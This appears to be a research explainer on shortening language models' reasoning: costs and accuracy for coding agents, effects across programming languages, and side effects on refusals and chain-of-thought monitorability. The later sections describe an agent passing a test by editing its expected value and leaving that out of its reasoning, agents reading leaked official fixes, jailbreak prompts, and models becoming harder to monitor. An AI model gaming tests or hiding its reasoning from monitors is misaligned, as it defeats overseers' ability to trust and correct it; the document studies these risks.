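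Python's low score in the table is a reason to be cautious when comparing languages. GPT-5 solved 95.7% of the original HumanEval problems in Python without supplied reasoning, but only 75.0% in the Python part of HumanEval-XL. Faulty tests or prompts may lower the scores in some languages. Comparisons within one language are safer, since a faulty test would affect every condition.

#### Reasoning from another model

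The models in this study were given plans written by GPT-5 Mini, so they did not have to work out the method themselves. Such a plan gives a weaker model a solution it might never have found, and GPT-5 Mini may have reasoned at length before writing it. The small average drop in performance with short plans is therefore not evidence that a model could do its own reasoning in a tenth of the tokens.

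The benefit of supplied reasoning also depended on how much help the model needed. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of OpenAI's models in the study, averaged 55.2% with no supplied reasoning, 71.1% with a short plan and 76.6% with a long trace. GPT-5 averaged 85.5%, 83.5% and 83.3%, so supplied reasoning of either length made it slightly worse. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, so it may have done hidden reasoning even when none was supplied.

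Jin and colleagues also had a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model write outlines using much the same template. Its outlines averaged 150 tokens, while GPT-5 Mini's averaged 380. Compared with direct answers, the fine-tuned model's outlines lowered average accuracy by 2 to 3 points, while GPT-5 Mini's raised it by about 5. A very short outline can be worse than no outline if its content is poor.

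### Prolog and Lisp

The 12 languages in *Multi-LCB* are all widely used. Models are trained on far less code in rarer languages. In one experiment with such a language, the model's reasoning became shorter, which was not the aim.

Prolog works differently from most languages. The programmer states facts and rules, and the interpreter, the program that runs the code, searches for values that satisfy them. For the 12 pens at $2 a pack, a rule could be:

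`cost(C) :- Packs is 12 // 3, C is Packs * 2.`

In *From Reasoning to Code*, Pennino, Raimondi and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5-Coder models to solve GSM8K word problems by writing Prolog. They used the group-based reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The model wrote some reasoning, then a program and a query, which the interpreter ran. It earned 1 point for a right answer, lost 1 point for a wrong one, and lost half a point if the program would not run. It also earned points for correct formatting, but the reward did not favour short reasoning.

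The 7-billion-parameter model nevertheless began to write less, and its performance got worse. Pennino and colleagues call this reasoning contraction. They then added a 1-point reward for reasoning that was between 90 and 130 tokens long. In another run, they also removed the KL penalty, a training term that keeps the model close to its original version. The table shows the share of problems the model solved at least once in four attempts, with one worked example in the prompt. The harder problems are GSM8K-style questions with two extra clauses.

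| | Before training | Ordinary training | With length reward | Length reward, no KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolog, GSM8K | 81.4% | 67.2% | 85.6% | 89.3% |
| Prolog, harder problems | 58.8% | 20.1% | 67.9% | 71.7% |
| Lisp, GSM8K | 81.1% | 86.3% | 86.4% | 86.8% |

With ordinary training, the retention ratio in Prolog was 0.83 on GSM8K but 0.34 on the harder problems, so a test on GSM8K alone would have missed most of the harm. In contest mathematics, compression also hurt performance most on hard problems.

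Pennino and colleagues attribute the fall to the KL penalty, which they think kept the model too close to its usual behavior in other languages. But the length reward reversed the fall even with the penalty in place, so the penalty cannot be the whole explanation. The loss of reasoning text probably caused some of the fall.

In Lisp, another language with little training data, the same model started from almost the same score as in Prolog but improved by 5 points after the same ordinary training on the same word problems. The length reward added almost nothing to that gain. Pennino and colleagues do not report reasoning lengths for Lisp, so it is unclear whether the reasoning stayed the same length or got shorter without hurting the score. Testing only Lisp would have missed the damage this training did to the model's performance in Prolog.

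The result is narrower than it may appear from the table. Without a worked example in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model's Prolog score rose from 63.7% to 71.4%, then fell to 66.7%, still above its starting point. The 3-billion-parameter model improved from about 35% to 78% under ordinary training. The reasoning was also only about 100 tokens long, which is very short for current reasoning models. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a model shortens reasoning that already has little to cut, which is a different case from halving a 10,000-token trace.

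### Fortran and the value of checking

A strong reasoning model can do much worse in a less familiar language, such as Fortran, even when its reasoning isn't shortened. In *Playing Psychic*, Fang, He and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to translate Java programs into C and into Fortran, a language from the 1950s that scientists still use for heavy computation. They made harder tasks by chaining programs together, so that the output of one became the input of the next.

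| | Java to C | Java to Fortran |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, single program | 94.0% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, three chained programs | 90.0% | 48.0% |
| QwQ-32B, single program | 84.4% | 42.4% |
| QwQ-32B, three chained programs | 55.0% | 11.3% |

The Java program already contains the method, so the model does not have to invent one. Nearly all the difficulty is in the earlier formula's *w*. Shorter reasoning might therefore hurt one language more than another when a model translates into an unfamiliar language, but Fang and colleagues did not shorten the reasoning.

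They did find that longer traces were more likely to end in a wrong answer. In code translation, the model was especially likely to fail when it kept describing the source code, apparently because it stalled there instead of writing the new program. As with the mathematical traces that Hassid and colleagues studied, this does not mean that a limit on reasoning length would help a stuck model.

Whether shorter reasoning would hurt translation into Fortran more than into C depends on whether the model can recognise its own mistakes in Fortran. Suppose that 6% of first translations into C are wrong and 42% of those into Fortran, which matches R1's final error rates on single programs, and that by checking its work the model repairs half of the wrong programs and spoils 1% of the right ones. Dropping the check would then lower accuracy by about 2 percentage points in C and 20 in Fortran. But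 a model that knows little Fortran may not notice that a line is invalid. If it repairs only 5% of the wrong Fortran programs, dropping the check would lower accuracy in Fortran by about 1.5 points, less than in C.

The gpt-oss results show no sign that less reasoning hurts performance more in languages where the models already do worse. Both models scored lowest in C# and Scala, but across the three temperatures they kept about as large a share of their scores in these languages as in the others, or slightly more. C# and Scala are mainstream languages, though, so the result may not apply to rarer ones such as Fortran.

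In all of these tests, the models also had to submit their programs without running them. A compiler would have reported many of the invalid lines immediately, even if the model could not find them by reasoning. Programmers normally give a coding agent access to a compiler, though this takes more turns and adds more text to read.

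## Do the savings and the accuracy hold on long software tasks?

Unlike the models in the language tests, a coding agent can run its programs. It starts with a repository (the full set of a project's files) and a request, such as fixing a reported bug. It searches the files, edits some, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again, often for dozens of turns. If the model reasons too little at the start and picks the wrong file, it may need many more turns to recover.

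Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench and its variants, which use real bug reports and feature requests from public projects. An agent solves a task if its changes pass the project's tests.

### Where an agent's tokens go

On each turn, the model reads everything in the session so far, and its new text then becomes part of what it reads next. Slightly simplified, the formula that Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, give for this is

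$$H_{i+1} = H_i \,\|\, (\theta_i, m_i, u_i) \,\|\, o_i$$

*H* is the accumulated text, and ∥ joins texts. On turn *i*, the model writes reasoning *θ*, a visible message *m* and tool calls *u*, and the tools return results *o*. Reasoning compression directly shortens only *θ*.

Yuan, Nayak and colleagues ran two open models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on five sets of tasks. Reasoning made up 46% to 68% of the output of Google's Gemma 4 31B, but 29% to 41% of the output of Qwen3.6-27B. Much of the rest was tool calls, which include the code the agent writes.

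Agents also read far more than they write. In *LoLBench* (2026), a test of long changes to large software systems, the average attempt took in 1.6 million tokens of new input and generated 146,000. Providers usually cache (store) text the model has already processed and charge less when the model rereads it. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight models on SWE-bench Verified and found that input accounted for most of the cost even with that discount.

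An invented example shows how this affects the savings. Suppose new input costs $5 per million tokens, cached input $0.50 and output $25. The agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files. On each turn it writes 600 tokens, 250 of them reasoning, and the tools return 2,000.

| | Full reasoning, 30 turns | Half the reasoning, 30 turns | Half the reasoning, 32 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | 7,500 | 3,750 | 4,000 |
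| All output tokens | 18,000 | 14,250 | 15,200 |
| New input tokens | 78,000 | 78,000 | 82,000 |
| Cached input tokens | 1.65 million | 1.60 million | 1.79 million |
| Cost | $1.67 | $1.55 | $1.68 |

Halving the reasoning saves 7% of the cost, and two extra turns wipe out the saving.

### Switching reasoning off can add turns

Yuan, Nayak and colleagues also ran both models with reasoning switched off. On a set of data-analysis tasks, Gemma's average rose from 18 turns to 109, and one run lasted 786. Gemma repeatedly tried to edit files, but 95% of its 2,757 attempts failed. Qwen usually needed more turns without reasoning too, but the increase was smaller.

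*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in a commercial model. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort level, it averaged 21.5 calls with effort set to "none" and 5.4 at "low", and "none" cost 4.6 times as much.

Lowering the effort without switching reasoning off had the opposite effect. On the SWE-bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, it averaged $1.24 and 28.4 calls at xhigh, but $0.27 and 14.7 calls at low. Of the $0.97 saved, $0.43 came from reading less input. Lowering the effort can therefore save much more than the cost of the reasoning tokens, because the agent also explores and checks less. These figures cover only tasks that the model solved at low effort.

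### The caveman prompt

The caveman prompt asks the model for terse text without filler words, but tells it to keep code and commands exact. Its developer advertises a saving of about 65% of output tokens. Two tests compared Claude Code with and without the prompt on the same tasks. Software developer Nathan Cavaglione chose 101 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, of which 92 gave valid pairs of runs (*I Tested The Viral Caveman Prompt On 100 Coding Tasks*, 2026). JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, used SkillsBench, a set of agent tasks that award partial credit (*Does Speaking to Agents Like Cavemen Really Save 65% of Tokens?*, July 2026).

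| | Cavaglione | JetBrains |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5, low effort |
| Valid pairs | 92 | 82 |
| Output tokens saved | 14% | 8.5% |
| Result without the prompt | 86 solved | mean score 0.326 |
| Result with the prompt | 83 solved | mean score 0.311 |
| Retention ratio | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The savings were small because an agent writes little prose. Cavaglione found that prose made up 13.3% of the output without the prompt and 9.5% with it. The rest was tool calls, file contents and code. If those are shares of tokens, prose shrank by about 800 tokens per run and the other output by about 1,300, so most of the 14% saving came from output other than prose. The 65% figure comes from chat, where nearly all the output is prose.

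Cavaglione's agent used more tokens with the prompt on 34% of tasks. In the worst case, output doubled. Both runs fixed the bug, but the one with the prompt also searched the rest of the project and edited a second file unnecessarily, making 69 tool calls instead of 24. Cavaglione suggests that a model told to be terse uses the saved effort to explore more, but chance is at least as good an explanation. Bai and colleagues ran each task four times with the same settings and found that the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Cavaglione ran each task only once per condition, so many tasks would use more tokens with the prompt even if it had no effect. The average number of turns also fell from 42 to 39 with the prompt, rather than rising as extra exploration would suggest.

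JetBrains found that small samples can be misleading. It measured a saving of 29.5% in its first trial, on ten tasks, but 6.7% when it ran ten tasks three times each. In the full test, runs with the prompt cost more in total ($40.60 against $36.39), entirely because of one task that cost $8.29 with the prompt and $0.33 without it. Excluding that task, the prompt saved 10%.

Neither test showed a clear loss of accuracy, but neither could have detected a small one. In the JetBrains test, 8 tasks scored higher with the prompt, 10 scored lower and 64 tied. By the usual test of statistical significance, a loss would have been significant only if at least 14 of the 18 tasks that differed had scored lower.

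The caveman prompt also targets visible text, not hidden reasoning, and neither test reports reasoning length separately. The small savings and steady accuracy therefore do not show whether an agent's reasoning is hard to compress or whether compressing it is safe.

### When instructions to be brief do harm

Limits on visible text can still lower accuracy. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code that capped the text between tool calls at 25 words and most final responses at 100. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss. After users complained about quality, the company ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after releasing it. Accuracy may have dropped because the model rereads its messages on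 later turns and can use them as working notes, even though they are not part of the hidden reasoning.

The same article describes a bug that deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The agent could still see its edits but not why it had made them, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Anthropic gives no scores for this, but the episode suggests that a coding agent uses its reasoning long after the turn in which it was written.

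An instruction to stop early can also make an agent skip reading something it needs. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, tested a prompt that asked for the smallest sufficient change and gave a rule for stopping. The prompt did no measurable harm on clearly specified tasks. On one ambiguous task, however, the agent failed the hidden tests in three of five runs with the prompt and in none of five without it. In the failed runs, the agent stopped after the visible tests passed, without opening the file that listed the requirements. Five runs is a small sample, but the cause of the failures is clear.

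### Scores at lower effort

Effort settings change the hidden reasoning. Weinberger and Hozez ran two Claude models on 25 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each with an official fix that changed at least two files and 40 lines. *GameASG-Bench* (2026) tests DeepSeek-V4-Flash on building games, and *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) includes results for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Lite. The table shows the number of tasks solved. The retention ratio compares low effort with the next level tested.

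| | Low | Medium | High | Above high | Retention ratio at low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, 25 hard tasks | 17 | | 18 | 16 | 0.94 |
| Sonnet 5, the same 25 tasks | 12 | | 19 | 17 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 47 games | 7 | | 19 | 18 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.4, 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks | 170 | 172 | | | 0.99 |

Opus 5 solved almost as many tasks at low effort as at high effort, while Sonnet 5 solved over a third fewer, although both worked on the same bugs with the same agent software. Sonnet 5 solved seven tasks only at high effort and none only at low effort. Chance may account for part of that gap, since many results changed when Weinberger and Hozez repeated the runs. Some failures recurred, and in those the low-effort run had fixed one part of the program but missed changes needed elsewhere.

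At low effort, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used 73% fewer reasoning tokens per task than at high effort (37,699 against 138,232) and built about a third as many working games. None of the three models tested above high effort benefited from the extra effort. Weinberger and Hozez found that every timeout and empty submission came from runs at high or xhigh effort.

Savings also look different once failures count. Weinberger and Hozez recommend dividing the average cost of an attempt by the chance of success:

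$$\text{cost per solved task} = \frac{\text{average cost per attempt}}{\text{share of attempts that succeed}}$$

Sonnet 5 cost $1.76 per solved task at low effort and $2.32 at high, a saving of 24%. The average attempt was 52% cheaper at low effort, but fewer attempts succeeded. Opus 5 kept nearly all of its per-attempt saving, costing $0.75 per solved task at low effort and $1.89 at high. These figures exclude the time people spend finding and repairing failed work.

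Lower effort can also change what an agent attempts. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) tests how well agents improve the methods used to train AI models. The mean score was 0.094 at the lowest effort and 0.196 at the highest. At low effort, agents mostly adjusted settings such as budgets and logging, while at high effort they changed the learning method.

#### Tests that distort the comparison

In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Opus 5 got full marks on two software-building tasks at all five effort levels, so the tasks were too easy to show any benefit from more reasoning.

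SWE-bench Pro, by contrast, can make high effort look better than it is. Its original version includes each project's history, where an agent can find the official fix. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at xhigh. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, the share of tasks the model solved at xhigh fell from 77% to 59%. Comparisons on the original version may therefore exaggerate how much ability is lost at low effort. Cavaglione switched off web search but does not mention removing the history, so access to the fixes may have raised both scores in the caveman test.

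We can also learn little about individual programming languages from these scores. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite contain only Python projects, and the headline scores for SWE-bench Pro combine several languages.

#### Choosing the effort level

Anthropic's experience suggests that test scores can understate the loss of quality that users notice. In March 2026 it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because its tests showed only slightly lower performance and much shorter waits. Users soon reported that the agent seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed the change after five weeks. The bug that deleted reasoning overlapped with the last part of that period, so it may have caused some of the complaints.

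Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest effort and raising it only when a solution fails a correctness check. For every model and benchmark they tested, this solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest effort, and it cost less for most of the commercial models. But it needs a reliable check, which users often lack. Weinberger and Hozez simulated a similar rule that raised the effort in response to warning signs during the run. It did so on about two thirds of tasks and gave no better balance of cost and success than a fixed setting.

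### Getting it right the first time

The largest reported effect of raising effort by one level is on how often the work needs no correction. Mehta, whose nearly equal total scores hid a defect in local setup, had Opus 4.7 build the same web application repeatedly at high and xhigh effort. The main comparison covers 36 of the study's 90 runs. At each effort level, six runs used the basic instructions, six added a browser-testing tool and six used a long prompt asking for polished design.

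| | Perfect first time, high | Perfect first time, xhigh | Median cost, high | Median cost, xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | $3.06 | $3.33 |
| With testing tool | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | $4.34 | $5.59 |
| With long design prompt | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | $4.28 | $5.17 |
| Total | 5 of 18 (28%) | 16 of 18 (89%) | | |

The extra effort raised costs by 9% to 29% and reduced the number of corrective prompts from 16 to 3. With the basic instructions, it added 27 cents per build and eliminated the need for corrections. The testing tool raised costs more than the extra effort did but didn't improve the functional score, because most faults were in installing and deploying the program, which browser tests don't cover.

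Mehta later added 12 runs with a one-paragraph design prompt, and these showed no benefit from xhigh effort, with one of six builds perfect at each level. Including these runs, 25% of builds were perfect at high effort and 71% at xhigh. The gain is still large, but it depends on what the user asks for. It may not come from more reasoning, since output with the basic instructions was about as long at both levels.

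### Price per token and cost per task

A model with a lower price per token can cost more to run. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on nine sets of questions, including contest mathematics, science and programming. In the paper's first version, from March 2026, the model with the lower list price cost more in 55 of 252 comparisons (21.8%). Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78% below GPT-5.2's, but it used about six times as many reasoning tokens and cost 22% more over all the questions ($643 against $527).

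When Chen and colleagues left out the cost of reasoning tokens, 70% of the reversals disappeared. The largest reversal was a factor of 28, but it compares Gemini 3 Flash with a model that apparently ran without extended reasoning. Chen and colleagues also set the models to reason as fully as possible, so lower effort settings might produce fewer reversals.

The results above are for single questions. An agent's token use also depends on how many turns it takes and how much text it rereads. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5 on the same bugs. The gap remained on tasks that every model solved. The models that used more tokens repeatedly viewed and edited the same files.

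The software around the model can matter even more. On small coding tasks, Weinberger and Hozez found that a solved task cost 5 to 30 times as much in Claude Code as in a simpler agent program, PI.DEV, though the models and prompts were the same and success rates were similar. Lowering effort with an automatic control cut Sonnet 5's costs by about 19% in Claude Code but by 75% in DeepSeek's agent software, which used heavy reasoning by default. Every run in DeepSeek's software succeeded, so the tasks were probably too easy to reveal any loss of accuracy.

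On the 25 hard tasks at low effort, Claude Sonnet 5 cost about $0.84 per attempt and Claude Opus 5 about $0.51, even though Sonnet is Anthropic's cheaper line per token. Opus 5 also solved five more of the tasks.

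## What can get worse while accuracy holds?

Most tests of compression score only whether the model reached a correct answer or wrote a working program. But a model should also refuse harmful requests, admit when it cannot answer, and work in languages other than English. Developers want to read its reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and programmers want code that is secure and easy to maintain. Compression training usually rewards none of these qualities. *Don't Overthink It: A Survey of Efficient R1-style Large Reasoning Models* (2025) warns that efficiency research often overlooks safety and made-up information.

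### Refusals, unanswerable questions and human languages

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, compared six compression methods with matched baselines on four tests:

- HarmBench contains 400 requests for harmful text. The score is the share of responses that an automatic judge, Llama Guard 3, classifies as safe.
- AgentHarm gives an agent 176 harmful tasks that take several steps and require tools. The score is the completion rate, so lower is better.
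- FaithEval, in the part used here, asks questions that the accompanying text does not answer. The score is the share of cases in which the model recognises this.
- MMLU-ProX asks MMLU-Pro's knowledge questions in 29 human languages. The score is accuracy.

The researchers tested more methods on Qwen3-8B than on any other model. L1 trains a model to keep to a requested length, "Be concise" is an instruction in the prompt, and TokenSkip drops individual tokens from the reasoning trace. The last row shows their own method, a form of preference training.

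| Qwen3-8B | HarmBench, safe | AgentHarm, completed | FaithEval | MMLU-ProX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before compression | 68.8% | 55.5% | 75.8% | 65.9% |
| L1-Exact | 58.8% | 61.7% | 79.0% | 68.2% |
| L1-Max | 58.0% | 61.3% | 76.2% | 67.2% |
| "Be concise" | 63.0% | 52.0% | 73.4% | 69.0% |
| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 54.3% | 75.0% | 60.3% |
| Preference training | 65.0% | 55.4% | 75.0% | 65.6% |

With L1-Exact, the model gave safe responses to 235 of the 400 harmful requests, down from 275, and completed more of the harmful agent tasks. But its scores on unanswerable questions and in the 29 languages went up, so compression would look like an improvement on those two measures alone. TokenSkip, by contrast, caused a small loss on HarmBench but a 5.6-point loss across the languages.

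Each model gave one response per prompt, always choosing the most probable next token, so the results do not show how much its behaviour varies. With 400 prompts, a gap of 3 or 4 points could easily come from the choice of prompts, but a gap of 10 points is hard to explain that way. The AgentHarm result is less certain because its 176 tasks are variations on only 44. A model can also complete more tasks because it became more capable rather than more willing.

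The gains across languages may partly reflect the test setup. Zeng, Chen and colleagues measured 63.0% on MATH-500 for uncompressed Qwen3-8B, while Xiang and colleagues measured 94.4%. Zeng, Chen and colleagues' setup may have cut off long responses, as ExpThink's may have, which would favour a model that writes less. The single figure for 29 languages could also hide a large loss in one of them.

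The automatic judge seems fairly reliable. Human reviewers checked 513 of its decisions and agreed with 463 (90%). The judge called 205 responses unsafe and the reviewers called 195 unsafe, so its errors largely cancelled out. But the published audit combines results from all the models, so we can't tell from it whether the judge treats compressed and uncompressed models alike.

### An efficiency score, and why not to average it

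Zeng, Chen and colleagues combine quality and length into one number for each test:

$$E = \left(\frac{\text{score after}}{\text{score before}}\right)^{2} \times \left(\frac{\text{length before}}{\text{length after}}\right)^{0.5}$$

A value of 1 means that the savings just make up for the loss in quality. The exponents give quality more weight than length. On HarmBench, L1-Exact cut the average length from 682 to 553 tokens, so

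$$E = \left(\frac{58.8}{68.8}\right)^{2} \times \left(\frac{682}{553}\right)^{0.5} = 0.73 \times 1.11 = 0.81$$

On MMLU-ProX, the same model scores 1.07 × 1.30 = 1.39. Zeng, Chen and colleagues report each test separately because the gain in languages would hide the loss of safety in any average. The last column of this table gives the average to illustrate this.

| Qwen3-8B | HarmBench | MMLU-ProX | FaithEval | Average |
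|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1-Exact | 0.81 | 1.39 | 1.29 | 1.16 |
| L1-Max | 0.83 | 1.40 | 1.28 | 1.17 |
| "Be concise" | 0.74 | 1.16 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| TokenSkip | 1.05 | 0.93 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| Preference training | 0.92 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.04 |

L1-Max has the highest average, although it gave the fewest safe responses. The pattern does not depend much on the exponents. Across nine combinations, the two L1 models scored below 1 on HarmBench and above 1 on the other two tests in 53 of 54 cases.

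Even the separate scores can hide a loss, because the formula lets shorter output compensate for unsafe answers. Halving the length makes up for losing 16% of the original score. In a compressed version of QwQ-32B-Preview, safe responses fell from 64.2% to 54.2%, about as large a drop as L1 caused in Qwen3-8B. Its output was half as long, so its efficiency score was 1.02. Zeng, Chen and colleagues suggest that this may be a favourable trade-off, but note that this is a single observation. A developer who cares about refusals would probably disagree, so the plain change in each score is the safer figure to use.

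### Different models lose different things

The same method can hurt one model's refusals and another's truthfulness. VeriThinker, in this table, shortens reasoning by training the model to verify answers.

| | HarmBench, safe | FaithEval | MMLU-ProX |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B, L1-Exact | 21.5% → 20.3% | 51.0% → 34.6% | 26.2% → 25.7% |
| R1-Distill 7B, L1-Exact | 30.5% → 29.0% | 60.2% → 56.4% | 35.5% → 39.7% |
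| R1-Distill 7B, VeriThinker | 30.5% → 29.5% | 60.2% → 62.8% | 35.5% → 25.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, compressed | 64.2% → 54.2% | 67.4% → 73.0% | 61.3% → 69.0% |

L1 barely changed DeepScaleR's score on HarmBench, but DeepScaleR already gave unsafe responses to nearly four in five harmful requests, so its safety had little room to get worse. The small R1-Distill models have the same limitation. A safety test of compression needs a model that reliably refuses harmful requests beforehand. The same requirement applies to programming languages such as Rust, which the model must already be able to write.

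Safety also depends on the details of the method. Some researchers shorten reasoning by merging the weights of two models. Zeng, Chen and colleagues tested five ways of merging on one base model. The base model responded safely to 71.5% of the HarmBench requests, two of the merged models to 75.2%, and the other three to between 62.0% and 64.5%.

### Is the shorter reasoning to blame?

Zeng, Chen and colleagues propose two explanations for the loss of safety but test neither. One is that compression training overwrites some of the weights that earlier training had adjusted for safety. The other is that a shorter trace leaves the model less room to assess whether a request is harmful.

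Their token counts show no simple link between length and safety. When the prompt included "Be concise", Qwen3-8B's average length on HarmBench rose from 682 to 880 tokens, but its share of safe responses fell. If the counts include the answer, the drop in safety may have caused the increase in length, because a refusal is usually shorter than a harmful answer. Thinkless, which trains a model to decide how deeply to reason, made R1-Distill 1.5B write more on all three tests, so that model's drop on FaithEval from 53.2% to 36.4% is not evidence against shorter reasoning.

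*Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models Under Compute Constraints* (Balaji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for both explanations. The researchers gave L1 models 60 jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around a model's safety training, and varied the requested reasoning length from 512 to 3,600 tokens. Longer reasoning gave safer responses with the same weights. Training also mattered. The 1.5-billion-parameter L1 model had trained only on mathematics and science, and was less safe than other models of its size. Another 300 rounds of L1 training, this time on safety prompts, made it safer while still teaching it to keep to a requested length.

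A length penalty does not always reduce refusals. In *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, Luc Feron and a co-author used Arora and Zanette's length penalty to train Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter NVIDIA model on mathematics. They gave these models, and R1-Distill 7B models that Arora and Zanette had trained, about 2,500 requests involving fraud and deception.

Terse refusals were about 3 to 8 points more common in the models with a length penalty than in versions trained without one, and refusals with an explanation were less common. The models complied about as often, with small differences in different directions, but a terse refusal gives users less idea of what the model would help with. These results are easier to interpret than those for L1, because the comparison models had the same additional training without the penalty.

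### A method with smaller losses

Zeng, Chen and colleagues designed a method to show that developers can shorten reasoning without giving up safety. They took pairs of responses from two public preference datasets and kept those in which the better response was also shorter. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO, which LoCo also uses.

On GSM8K and MATH-500, this method shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 19.3% with almost no change in accuracy. No score in the first table worsened by more than 3.8 points. But on harmful requests, the method reduced length by only 5%, while TokenSkip reduced it by 27% and lost slightly less safety. On the two AIME exams, the preference-trained model wrote 4% to 7% more than before and solved one fewer problem on each.

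R1-Distill 7B is a better example:

| R1-Distill 7B | Score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, safe | 30.5% → 34.8% | 738 → 567 |
| FaithEval | 60.2% → 63.4% | 373 → 231 |
| MMLU-ProX | 35.5% → 37.3% | 846 → 673 |

All three scores rose while the output shrank by 20% to 38%, so shorter output does not inevitably make a model less trustworthy. The reason trustworthiness did not fall is less clear. The preference data covered a wider range of requests than the mathematics problems used for L1, but Zeng, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of the data from that of DPO.

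### Does a shorter trace reveal less?

Monitorability is how well a reader of a model's chain of thought can detect what drove the model's answer. This reader, called a monitor, is often another model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that in almost every setting, monitors did much better when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only actions and final outputs.

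A length penalty could make the reasoning less informative because it discourages text that explains a choice without helping to reach it. If a coding agent makes a failing program pass by changing the test's expected result, a sentence such as "I'll just change the expected value" would be the clearest evidence of cheating. Omitting that sentence would shorten the response, and the program would still pass.

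#### The planted-hint test

Researchers often measure disclosure by planting a hint:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the same question again, but the prompt now contains a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular option.
3. The researchers keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. They count how often the reasoning in those cases discloses the hint.

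The result depends on what counts as disclosure. Suppose the model first gives the right price for 12 pens, $8, but switches to $9 after a hint that a professor favours $9.

| Invented reasoning | Mentions the hint | Admits relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| "The professor says $9, so I'll choose $9." | Yes | Yes |
| "The professor says $9, but I should work it out myself. I get $9." | Yes | No |
| "4 packs at $2 each comes to $9." | No | No |

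Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", and reported that length penalties made disclosure of the hint less common. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* tested models on 5,000 MMLU questions and used a language model to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. By that measure, disclosure became more common in all three kinds of model as the penalty got stronger.

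The two findings may be compatible. When Feron and the co-author counted mentions instead, they largely reproduced Arora and Zanette's figures. As the second invented trace illustrates, mentions could fall while admissions rise if training removes passages in which the model names the hint but claims to ignore it. However, the rates also depended heavily on where in the prompt the hint appeared, so the definition is not the only difference between the experiments.

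The change in length explains only part of the increase in admissions, leaving about 59% unexplained with the strongest penalty. At the same length, the models trained with a penalty were more likely than the original model to admit relying on the hint. They were also more likely to admit using it when asked afterwards, even when shown the original model's reasoning instead of their own. Feron and the co-author have no convincing explanation for any of this.

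The rate of admission also covers only answers that switched to the hint, so it could rise even if the model became more biased and followed bad hints more often. All three models are small.

#### Evidence that length helps the monitor

OpenAI measured monitorability with 13 evaluations and found that models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. It also warned that limiting reasoning length might reduce monitorability. The evaluation results come mainly from changing how much a model reasons, whereas the hint experiments compare models before and after training. A low effort setting could therefore make a model harder to monitor even if a mild length penalty does not.

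One possible remedy from the same research is to use a small model at high effort, which can be about as capable as a larger model at low effort and easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation this requires a monitorability tax. Asking the model follow-up questions about its answer also helped with monitoring, especially at lower effort. Most of that benefit came from reading the reasoning behind the follow-up answers, because the answers alone revealed less.

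Compression can make a model's reasoning less monitorable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which this happened. The researchers added a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, and the model became more monitorable again. This did not require training against a monitor, which could teach a model to hide things. The experiment does not show how often ordinary compression methods reduce monitorability.

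#### A wider trend

Frontier models are also becoming harder to monitor for other reasons. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two abilities as warning signs, performing well without written reasoning and controlling what the reasoning contains. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved the first, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase the second. Both are imperfect measures of monitorability, but OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

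The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from pre-release tests of models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

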